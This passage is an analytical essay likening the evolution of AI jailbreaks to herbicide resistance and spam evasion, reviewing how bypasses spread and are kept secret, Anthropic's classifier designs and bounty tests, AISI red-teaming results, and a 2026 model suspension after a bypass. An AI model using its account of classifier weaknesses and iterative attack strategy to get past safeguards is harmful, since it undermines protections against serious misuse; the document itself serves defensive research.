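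This method assumes that attackers do not learn from their failures, but someone who can tell that an attempt came close can build on it. Suppose a bypass needs two features, and an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing each. Finding both at once takes a million attempts on average. If the attacker can recognise the first feature and keep it, finding both takes about 2,000. Weeds can similarly build up resistance in steps, through creeping resistance.

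The filter can also benefit when attempts are not independent. If a million people all paste in the same ten failed prompts, they have tested little more than ten prompts. A language model's answers vary, so repeating a prompt that it usually refuses can eventually succeed, as Jones and colleagues found. But a classifier that always gives the same text the same score will keep blocking any prompt it has blocked once.

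The number of real attempts is uncertain too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found 54 bypasses and 19,650 harmless prompts in real chatbot conversations from 2023, a rate of about 0.27%. This is a lower bound, because they checked by hand only the prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model. At that rate, a service receiving a million prompts a day would collect a million attempts in about a year, and one receiving 100 million a day would do so in less than four days.

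### How a bypass spreads

Weeds usually pass on resistance once a year, but a person can copy a bypass in seconds. Suppose one person finds a bypass and the number of users doubles every day. The bypass will have 8 users if the company repairs the filter on day 3, and 16,384 if the repair comes on day 14. These figures are also illustrations, and daily doubling could not last long, since the bypass would have more than a billion users by day 30.

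A population that doubles daily grows twentyfold in 4.3 days. In the earlier example of a field sprayed with glyphosate, the odds of resistance took a year to grow that much. The important number for a company is how many times a bypass's users double before the repair. If a bypass started with one user and the number doubled weekly, it would have only four users when the company repaired it on day 14.

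Shen and colleagues observed bypasses spreading much more slowly than daily doubling. Bypasses generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. But the data covered only people who posted bypasses, not those who copied and used them without posting, so the number of users may have grown faster than the number of posts.

Prompts within a family shared much of their wording, which is some evidence that people also pass on variations by editing each other's work. Two people can arrive at similar wording independently, but this becomes less likely as the shared text gets longer.

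### Do working bypasses last longer?

The third condition is that techniques persist because they work. Shen and colleagues found that about nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small families was shared by two accounts over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the larger families. The researchers suggest that people spread effective bypasses and made new versions of them, while ineffective ones disappeared.

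The difference in lifespan is weaker evidence than it looks. A family's lifespan is the time from its first prompt to its last, so families with more prompts tend to have longer lifespans even if people post at random. A bypass could also spread because a well-known account shared it, just as a gene can become common by chance.

Piet and colleagues offer better evidence that success mattered. They used archived copies of a website where users could upvote bypasses that worked and downvote those that did not. The site listed 76 general-purpose bypasses that fitted the study, and different ones became popular at different times in 2023. They did not observe how often people used each bypass, so they estimated daily use by simulating users who chose according to the votes. Half of the simulated users chose by total votes and half by how quickly votes were rising, which built some turnover into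 the data.

Piet and colleagues then trained a detector on the first month of this simulated traffic, together with real prompts, and tested it on the next nine months. The share of bypasses it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. No one was trying to evade this detector, since it existed only in the study. They attribute the rise to companies training their models against known bypasses, after which people switched to others. A detector protecting a real chatbot might get worse faster, because attackers would see which prompts it blocked.

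The two studies together make it likely that bypasses undergo selection, because people produced many variants and copied them, and a voting system rewarded success. Neither study ran the most direct test, which would be to measure how closely a technique's spread followed its success rate against a particular filter.

If selection operates on bypass attempts, a working bypass has a greater advantage when the filter stops more of the other attempts. When a filter stops 95% of attempts, a technique that always works gets through 20 times as often as the average attempt. A resistant weed has the same advantage over susceptible plants when the herbicide kills 95% of them. If the filter stops 99.9% of attempts, the advantage is a thousandfold. A stronger filter can still be much safer overall, because people may take far longer to find a bypass.

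### What a bypass costs

A bypass would have its own fitness cost if it confused the model so much that the answers were useless. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most effective bypasses reduce capable models' abilities only slightly. Developers therefore cannot count on poor answers to make people abandon a working bypass.

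Resistance that makes weeds survive or reproduce less well can become rarer when farmers stop spraying, but keeping an unused bypass has no comparable disadvantage. If a company removed an old safeguard that seemed unnecessary, someone could try the old techniques again the same day, though some might no longer work on a newer model.

### What makes attackers faster than weeds

Bypasses probably evolve faster than herbicide resistance because attackers, unlike weeds, search deliberately. They can study a failure, change one thing and try again, or combine ideas from several people. This matters most when they can tell from the filter's response whether they are getting closer.

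A weed that glyphosate kills before it sets seed leaves no descendants, but a blocked user can try again. The filter therefore stops a technique but not necessarily the person who devised it, who may be better at bypassing the filter after many failed attempts. Closing the person's account is closer to killing the weed, but only if the company can identify the person and keep them from returning.

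People can also share a bypass technique with strangers immediately, and it sometimes works on other products. A weed can usually pass resistance only to its offspring, so resistance has to evolve separately in most species. According to NIST, when attackers find a previously unknown weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness. This makes shared weaknesses more dangerous, even when different companies own the filters.

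### What slows attackers down

Spraying a field exposes nearly every weed to selection, but most people who use a chatbot never try to get past its filter. Ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, don't help anyone discover a bypass, so the number of attempts depends on how many people are probing the filter rather than on total traffic.

Those harmless users do not act as a refuge, though, because their conversations do not compete with bypasses or dilute them. Adding more harmless users therefore does not make bypasses less effective.

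Being rare can even help attackers hide. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is a bypass, and a detector catches nearly all bypasses but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, it will flag about 10 bypasses and 1,000 harmless prompts, so reviewers would have to look through roughly a hundred false alarms for every real bypass.

Defenders' biggest advantage is that they can change the filter. Glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 1974, while a company can retrain a classifier as soon as it learns of a new bypass. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on data that included the latest prompts, labeled by the detector itself. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of bypasses, compared with about 4% for a version trained only once. Using correct human labels each week worked no better.

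Retraining on a detector's own labels worked because the bypasses in these data changed gradually. Piet and colleagues warn that this retraining fails against a completely new technique, which the detector may label as harmless and then learn to allow. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design prompts to evade it. The result therefore shows that frequent updates can keep up with gradual change, but it does not cover attackers who watch for each update.

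Vassilev similarly argues for constant updating, because prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against new ones. NIST says the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. Under the discovery formula, the average number of attempts needed for a success is 1/*p*, so if *p* is one in a million and each attempt costs one cent, a bypass costs about $10,000 to find. Reducing *p* tenfold raises the cost to $100,000. That would deter many amateurs but not a government, and an attacker who can search in steps would pay much less.

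### Secrecy can help either side

Attackers can keep a bypass secret, which slows its spread but delays repair of the filter. Shen and colleagues found one family of prompts that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites. People in the Discord groups had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

Whether secrecy leads to more use depends on how quickly the company would otherwise have responded. If ten people share a secret bypass for 142 days and each uses it once a day, they will use it 1,420 times. If a public bypass has one user on day 0 and the number of users doubles daily, it will have been used only 15 times by the end of day 3, but 32,767 times by the end of day 14. When a company repairs public bypasses quickly, secret ones may therefore cause more of the remaining harm.

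Quick repairs may also favour secrecy, because bypasses that few people discuss will tend to survive longest. A farmer can see resistant weeds once they fill a field, but a widely used bypass may go unnoticed if every user keeps quiet and the filter records each conversation as harmless.

### When one success is enough

The first glyphosate-resistant plant in a field does almost no damage. The farmer loses money only after its descendants have multiplied, so there is usually time to respond, though many farmers don't notice the problem early enough.

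An AI filter can fail in the same way for minor harms. If a bypass helps people write fraudulent emails, the damage grows with the number of users, and fixing the filter early prevents most of it. For the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a single success by someone able to use the answer could be catastrophic, a point Jones and colleagues make about high-stakes risks.

Selection is therefore a poor guide to the most serious risk, which depends mainly on how soon a capable person finds the first bypass. A repair might come too late whether it is made on day 3 or day 14. Selection matters again if that person is not skilled at bypassing filters and has to wait for a technique to spread.

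### Is this just adversarial search?

A computer scientist could object that the comparison with weeds is unnecessary. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who changes messages to evade it. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such contests, already accounts for purposeful search, the resources each side uses and defenders who respond. The biological account leaves out most of this or includes it only as exceptions.

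The objection is largely right about how people discover bypasses. That field is a better starting point than pigweed for predicting what a skilled attacker will do next. Weeds are more useful for understanding a large population, where most people copy bypasses and few invent them. The many one-time contributors in the 2023 data suggest that a technique can become common without anyone planning it or understanding why it works.

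Weeds also show how a defence can seem effective until shortly before it fails. Suppose that a filter blocks 95% of attempts and that 1 in 10,000 attempts uses a new bypass that always works. If the odds that an attempt uses the bypass double each day, the filter will still block about 94% of attempts after a week, but only about 36% after two weeks. The weed table showed the same pattern over years. A company that monitors only its overall block rate could miss the first week of growth, when a repair would do the most good.

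Farmers dropped other herbicides because glyphosate worked so well, which left them more exposed when it stopped working. A company could make the same mistake by removing other safeguards after a filter performs well. An analysis of one filter and one attacker would miss this because it leaves out those other safeguards.

Other software is a better guide than weeds for predicting how quickly bypasses will appear and spread. Piet and colleagues compare their detectors to antivirus programs and report that bypasses drift over time much as malicious software does. Malicious software, too, adapted because people could see a defence working and change their methods in response.

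## How did people adapt to earlier filters that everyone shared?

Spammers have evaded email filters since the 1990s, and by 2012 social media users were respelling banned words to get past shared filters. These cases are closer to AI filters than weeds are, because the adversaries are human. The records can show whether people adapted after a filter arrived and whether it stayed useful. Whether people adapted faster because so many places used the same filter is harder to tell, since that requires a comparison with places where filters varied.

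### How a spam filter scores a message

Bayesian and heuristic filters dominated commercial spam filtering products in the 2000s, according to a review by Carpinter and Hunt. Bayesian filters learn from the words in past messages, and heuristic filters apply rules that people write.

A simple Bayesian filter compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the words as independent and multiplies their effects:

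odds of spam = starting odds × product over all words of [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Suppose "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages. Its presence makes the odds of spam ten times as high, and a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail cancels it out. Spammers therefore lowered their messages' scores both by disguising incriminating words and by adding innocent ones.

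SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines a Bayesian filter with written rules. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, explains that each rule checks for a particular sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and has a score. The filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and classifies the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. Anyone can download SpamAssassin, so a spammer could test messages against it privately before sending them. Attackers can't do this with an AI classifier that runs only on a company's servers.

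### Which spamming techniques died out

Pu and Webb's 2006 paper, *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, treats spam as something that evolves. They ran SpamAssassin's tests on a public archive averaging about 38,900 spam messages a month to measure how many messages used each technique. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 236 of the study's 495 techniques (48%) disappeared or nearly disappeared during the study, 64 (13%) persisted, and 195 (39%) fluctuated or showed a mixture of trends.

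Pu and Webb thought that effective detection drove some spam techniques to extinction. Their main example was using HTML, the code that formats web pages, to hide words from filters. This became common in 2003 and then slowly declined. Other techniques, such as putting illegal characters in subject lines, persisted even though filters could detect them. Pu and Webb suggested that something else in the spammers' environment kept these in use.

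Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007. They found that 51% of techniques died out, 31% persisted and 18% fluctuated. The share that died out is close to the original figure, but this is weak confirmation. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted techniques into groups, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own method, which also counted techniques as extinct if they had been absent for most of the study.

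### Did the filters cause the changes?

Both studies used a single version of SpamAssassin, so they could not compare spam before and after each new set of rules. In 2010, Guerra and colleagues made that comparison by running six releases of the filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They switched off the rules that consult outside lists of known spammers and kept only those that examine the message itself.

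Most spam techniques became less common after a release of the filter began to detect them. An invalid message identifier that imitated Microsoft Outlook's appeared in 23% of spam before one release and 1% afterwards. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%. The rules that each release introduced also matched later spam less and less often, except for those in the 2009 release, probably because spammers had not had time to react.

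Spammers could adapt quickly. The best of the six filter releases, from January 2007, detected more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

This is good evidence that adaptation followed deployment, but the filter may not have caused all of it. Developers write rules for techniques that are already common, and a technique at the height of its popularity is likely to decline anyway. For example, Guerra and colleagues see the history of the rules as support for Pu and Webb's explanation, but the hiding of words with HTML began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's first rules against it appeared in June 2004. Other filters may have caught it earlier.

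Some techniques became more common after the filter began to detect them. Illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1% of spam to 5% and declined only after 2008. If a rule adds too few points to block a message, spammers have little reason to avoid it. Some features may also have been hard to change. Of the ten persistent techniques Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself. By then, many spammers were sending messages through networks of hijacked computers, and these features may have come with the computers.

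An earlier study by Sullivan (2004) concluded that spam changed slowly, contrary to the common belief that it was volatile. A component that stayed stable over time accounted for 70% of the information in his data, and one that changed accounted for 16%. He had only 2,500 messages, but the later work partly supports him because it found that much old spam remained in circulation.

### Did spam filters stay useful?

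SpamAssassin's developers kept up by replacing rules constantly. The last column of this table combines figures from Guerra and colleagues to estimate how much of the whole 1998–2010 archive each release could detect:

| Release | Rules | Added | Removed | Share of archive detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2002 | 655 | – | – | 30% |
| 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 | 39% |
| 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 | 35% |
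| 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 | 44% |
| 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 | 80% |
| 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 | 87% |

The 2009 release detected almost three times as much of the archived spam as the 2002 release did, with fewer rules. Its developers had the advantage of having already seen most of this spam. The archive also contains no legitimate mail, so the figures can't show whether later releases blocked more harmless messages.

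Old rules remained useful because many spammers did not adapt. In 2010, almost half of all spam belonged to a group that the filter's 2007 and 2009 releases detected at least 99% of the time. Another fifth belonged to a group that even the 2002 release detected more than half the time. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old software or still believed that their methods worked. They warn that a filter updated only against the newest spam may let older kinds back in. Similarly, an AI company that retrained its classifier only on recent bypasses could let older ones work again.

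Other evidence also suggests that spam filters remained effective. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project, tracked spam and the SpamAssassin filter for two years and found no substantial change in the filter's effectiveness. In TREC, an annual evaluation of text-search and filtering systems, researchers produced new best-performing spam filters in 2005, 2006 and 2007. However, the student project covers only a short period, and the TREC results measure progress in the laboratory.

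Spammers kept going despite filters. Irwin and Friedman cite an estimate that up to 80% of attempts to send email were spam. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *Is Email Business Dying?*, examined 15 years of messages and concluded that the spam business was not dying but had become more capricious. Scientific American went further in its introduction to an excerpt from Brunton's *Spam*, writing that scientists fought "a constantly losing battle" to stop spammers. That is fair if winning means ending spam, but a filter is still useful if it keeps most spam out of people's inboxes.

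Keeping spam out was expensive. The Taipei Times (2006) reported a forecast that the market for message security, mostly anti-spam services, would grow from $675 million in 2005 to $2.6 billion by 2009.

None of these studies tested whether spammers adapted faster because many people used the same filter. SpamAssassin's popularity gave spammers a reason to study it, but to measure the effect, researchers would have to compare it with a similar filter that few people used.

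### Banned hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012, Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users soon began misspelling them. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) studied 17 tags that Instagram had banned or placed behind a warning, and found 672 variant spellings, about 40 per tag.

Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts with variant spellings received more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often. The ban may have made the community's members more extreme, or it may have driven away less committed users and left a more extreme group behind. To judge whether the ban did more harm than good, researchers would also need to know how many people it kept from finding this material, which they can't learn from the spellings or likes.

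*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) used the same data to study how the spellings changed. The study analysed 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and measured each variant's edit distance from the original word, which is the smallest number of letters someone must add, remove or replace to get from one spelling to the other. For "colour" and "color", the distance is one. After the ban, variants became more common and moved further from the original words. Spellings four changes away increased sharply, while those one change away did not.

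New members drove this shift. People who had joined within the last ten weeks used the most distorted spellings, then gradually returned to more ordinary ones, while later arrivals pushed the distortion further. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged. Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some were people Instagram had already banned, who had opened new accounts and were trying to avoid a second ban. If so, the bans helped select for stronger evasion.

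Twitter did not ban these tags, so it allows a comparison between platforms with and without the filter, which the spam studies lack. Only 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 relevant tweets contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After Instagram's ban, the share of posts with variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. Of the 608 tweets with variants, only 23 used a spelling that differed from the original by more than one change.

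The gap between 15.0% and 51.9% probably exaggerates the effect. Researchers could not search Instagram for many of the banned tags, so they found posts through tags that still worked, which biased the sample towards posts with variants. The Twitter sample also began only three months before the ban, which is too short to establish a trend. But the rise on Instagram and the near absence of elaborate misspellings on Twitter are good evidence that the ban caused people to adapt.

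The comparison shows the effect of a ban, but not the effect of many platforms sharing the same one. To test the effect of sharing, researchers would need to compare a word list that every platform used with lists that differed between platforms.

Chancellor's team suggested keeping the tags searchable but adding links to organisations that offer help, or recommending recovery-related terms in the search box. People would then have less reason to invent new spellings. An AI company can use this approach less often, because adding a helpline link to instructions for a weapon does not make them safer.

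### Coded language after the hashtag bans

Many people now use coded language, called algospeak, to avoid automated moderation. *Stronger Together (2025)* gives the example of "unalive", which people use in place of words for killing and suicide. Some people use algospeak without wanting to cause harm, because the same filters can also block discussion of sensitive subjects.

Coded language about eating disorders has continued to change. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms and users invent new ones to avoid the bans. Users also communicate through images and sounds that a text filter cannot detect. A video can therefore look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the current code, and a dataset of such videos soon goes out of date.

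Heavier disguise can make a message harder for its audience to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this effect with 20 false statements about COVID-19. They disguised each statement in seven ways, each at five levels, which gave 700 messages. They asked seven language models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to work out the original words.

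Statements with code words lost their meaning well before they escaped detection. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the models, half of the statements escaped detection after an average of 2.7 code words, but with one code word the model could recover the original in only about 40% of cases. Replacing words with similarly spelled ones preserved more of the meaning. Half of the statements escaped detection after about 4.2 replacements, and the model could still recover at least half of the original words until about 4.6. With only 20 statements, the difference between 4.2 and 4.6 is too small to mean much.

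The study used language models as readers, and people who share a code may understand far more than a model does. Fillies and colleagues expect this, since in their theory shared knowledge lets a group use heavier disguise. Evasion is therefore harder for someone who wants to reach strangers than for someone writing to a close community.

The need to be understood by other people limits evasion on social media much more than it limits attacks on a chatbot, because a bypass of an AI filter only has to work on the model.

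### The argument about software monoculture

Some security researchers made the comparison with farming more than twenty years ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers endangered security. They warned that nearly all users relied on one operating system and so shared its vulnerabilities, in an introduction that Mandl (2003) posted to a mailing list as *CyberINsecurity*. An attack that worked on one computer could therefore work on most of the others.

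*The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes the report's warning that critical infrastructure could fail "in a single blow" and its conclusion that "the goal must be to break the monoculture". According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the report said the reasons for avoiding monoculture were as obvious in computing as in farming. It called for government intervention and for Microsoft to publish certain technical specifications. Geer lost his job at the security company @stake over the report, which the company said he had released without its approval. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer later wrote that he and his co-authors were not the first to use "monoculture" this way, and credited the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who had probably used it in 1997.

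This argument is mainly about how far one failure can spread, while the history of glyphosate is mainly about how quickly resistance evolves. A shared operating system could make each successful attack more damaging even if attackers took just as long to find a flaw. They might also find flaws sooner, because a popular system is worth more effort to attack. But the number of attacks on Windows can't show that this happened. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) notes that the report blamed Microsoft's complex code as well as its monopoly, and complex code would probably have had many flaws even with fewer users.

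Diversity also has drawbacks. An organisation with several operating systems has to train its staff on each and ensure its software runs on all of them. It may also be easier to attack if an intruder who breaks into any one computer can reach the rest. A company that chose its systems only for variety could end up with some that were worse than the one it had before.

A single system can also be quicker to repair, because one company can fix a flaw for nearly everyone and many researchers examine the same code. With ten systems, ten companies have to find and repair their own flaws, and some will be slow. In 2003, however, users often had to install repairs themselves, so computers could stay vulnerable long after Microsoft had fixed a flaw.

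There is more reason to expect quick repair when an AI filter runs on a company's own servers, because users don't have to install the update. This doesn't apply to models that people download and run themselves.

In March 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code. Copies of the system would then differ in ways that can defeat an attack designed for one fixed arrangement, while Microsoft could still send every user the same repair. Geer told CIO Insight that Microsoft's direction gave him a sense of "total vindication", though he thought the risks of its near-monopoly had not changed. Microsoft's decision supports his view that identical copies are a weakness, but it also suggests that a company can reduce that weakness without breaking up the monoculture.

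## What has happened to AI safety filters after deployment?

AI safety filters have a much shorter public history than spam filters, and most of it comes from tests in which companies invite people to break a filter. These tests show how much effort a bypass takes, but rarely whether a filter becomes less effective over years of use, as glyphosate did. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results, for its Constitutional Classifiers filter.

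### How Anthropic built the first version

The classifiers learn from AI-written examples that follow a list of rules. Anthropic generated the examples for the first version with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary Claude model would have declined to write many of the harmful ones. The company also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and asked it to invent new attacks. Since the rules are in plain language, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating more examples.

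The first version had separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it, without seeing the request. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, the system stopped the answer at the first *t* for which

*p*ₜ ≥ threshold

This let users start reading before the answer was complete. But the system can't take back text it has already shown, and a single mistaken high score is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

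### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded one of its Claude models. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and 183 took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, one that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks over two months, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody found a universal bypass, and no participant got more than six answers as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

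Anthropic traced one report of apparent success to a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The classifier had worked and flagged the answer, but the error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version. That version stopped more than 95% of machine-written attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Its classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant.

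In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. All 339 passed the first question, which suggests that the count leaves out people who did not. Only four passed the eighth, so getting one forbidden answer was far easier than getting all eight. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a universal bypass and considered a second borderline.

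Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so this was a rare public test of a fixed filter against people determined to beat it. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. If successes had been independent and equally likely on each day, the chance of all four falling in those two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%, so the success rate probably rose during the week.

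The most likely reason is that participants learned from earlier attempts and needed time to work through eight levels. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort. A week was too short to show whether a successful technique would spread. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. A company running a real service could also have started repairs as soon as it learned of a bypass.

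### What changed in January 2026

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers: an answer can look harmless when it is checked without the request. Anthropic therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. Testers found less than half as many serious bypasses per attempt, but the filter cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the computing required, Anthropic added a lightweight first check on every conversation and used the more compute-intensive classifier only on those it flagged as suspicious. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but does not cause a refusal, so the company can make that stage very sensitive.

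In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined its score with that of a separate classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier each give a score that is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. They tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. Anthropic also trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one stray high score would not block a harmless answer.

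The company had people attack four systems in turn. It counted a bypass as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
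| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. According to Anthropic, the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The evidence that it is harder to bypass is weaker, because it rests on a single serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and prizes also changed between rounds, and the systems guarded different models.

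No one found a universal bypass of the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. There is reason to be cautious about this result, because participants in the bounty programme also found no universal bypass of the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate in what it calls a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The term normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. This is a good way to measure false positives, but it cannot show how attackers would respond to the filter, since they would not have noticed it.

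### The British government's attempts to break filters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, works with AI companies to attack their safeguards and fix the weaknesses it finds. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found a universal bypass in every system they tested. With these bypasses, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

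Some safeguards have nevertheless become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a technique that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

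The gap between well and poorly defended systems is almost as large as that improvement. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, gives figures for the same model attacked on different subjects and for recent models from different companies:

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
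| The same model, other harmful subjects and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies calls the time needed to break a system's safeguards "a pretty rough metric". AISI doesn't name the two systems released six months apart, so part of the difference may reflect two companies' priorities rather than progress over time. But Davies also reports that his team at AISI developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improved. If the later system faced better attackers, the comparison understates how much stronger its safeguards were.

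AISI attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (*R*² = 0.097). Companies have concentrated their safeguards on biological weapons, partly because the subject has few harmless uses, so a filter can block requests about it without inconveniencing many people.

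Unlike a weed, which can't move to a field where the farmer sprays something weaker, a person who fails to get past one company's filter can try another company's model, whose filter may be weaker. They can also download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and cheaply remove its safeguards. AISI cites estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and argues that strong filters on the leading models can still delay misuse long enough for society to prepare.

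Cybersecurity filters have been easier to break than the best biological ones. In each of several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2026, AISI found universal bypasses of the cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers could see the exact policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. The results therefore show that weaknesses remained after each repair, but they don't measure how quickly an outsider would find them.

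OpenAI also searched for bypasses automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. It then tested the best bypass on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the bypass and 83.6% without it, so the bypass barely affected the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the model completed 10% of the tasks using the bypass at first and none after OpenAI made further repairs, though that last result applies only to this bypass.

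Other bypasses make the model perform worse. Anthropic tried two techniques of the kind that had worked against its first classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Because the penalty depends on the technique, attackers have a reason to keep looking for one that reduces performance less. The fitness penalty of resistance in weeds also varies, from severe to almost nothing.

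In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search got past the strongest deployed classifiers but triggered so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned.

### Do people still copy bypasses?

In 2023, people could find working bypasses on forums and prompt-sharing websites. Shen and colleagues' collection from that year takes its title from "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that Anthropic cites as an example of a universal bypass. Piet and colleagues' 2025 study tracked how popular bypasses replaced one another, but its data also came from 2023. Both are useful as history, but they can't show how much people attacking filters in 2026 copy one another.

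AISI's tests offer some indirect evidence that attackers may still get past weak filters by copying known techniques but have to develop new ones for the strongest filters. The expert who needed only 10 minutes used a public technique, while the one who needed seven hours had to develop a new one. AISI also found that basic, widely available bypasses still worked on some recent systems.

The strongest filters may have made the sharing of bypass techniques matter more than their discovery. A new technique is harder to find, but once someone shares it, others may be able to use it with little effort. The hours an expert spends on the first success therefore don't measure how many people could repeat it afterward.

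### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a bypass led to the worldwide suspension of a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

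Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government placed both models under export controls on 12 June.

The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

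Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration gave national security as its reason for the order and feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order contained no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a bypass.

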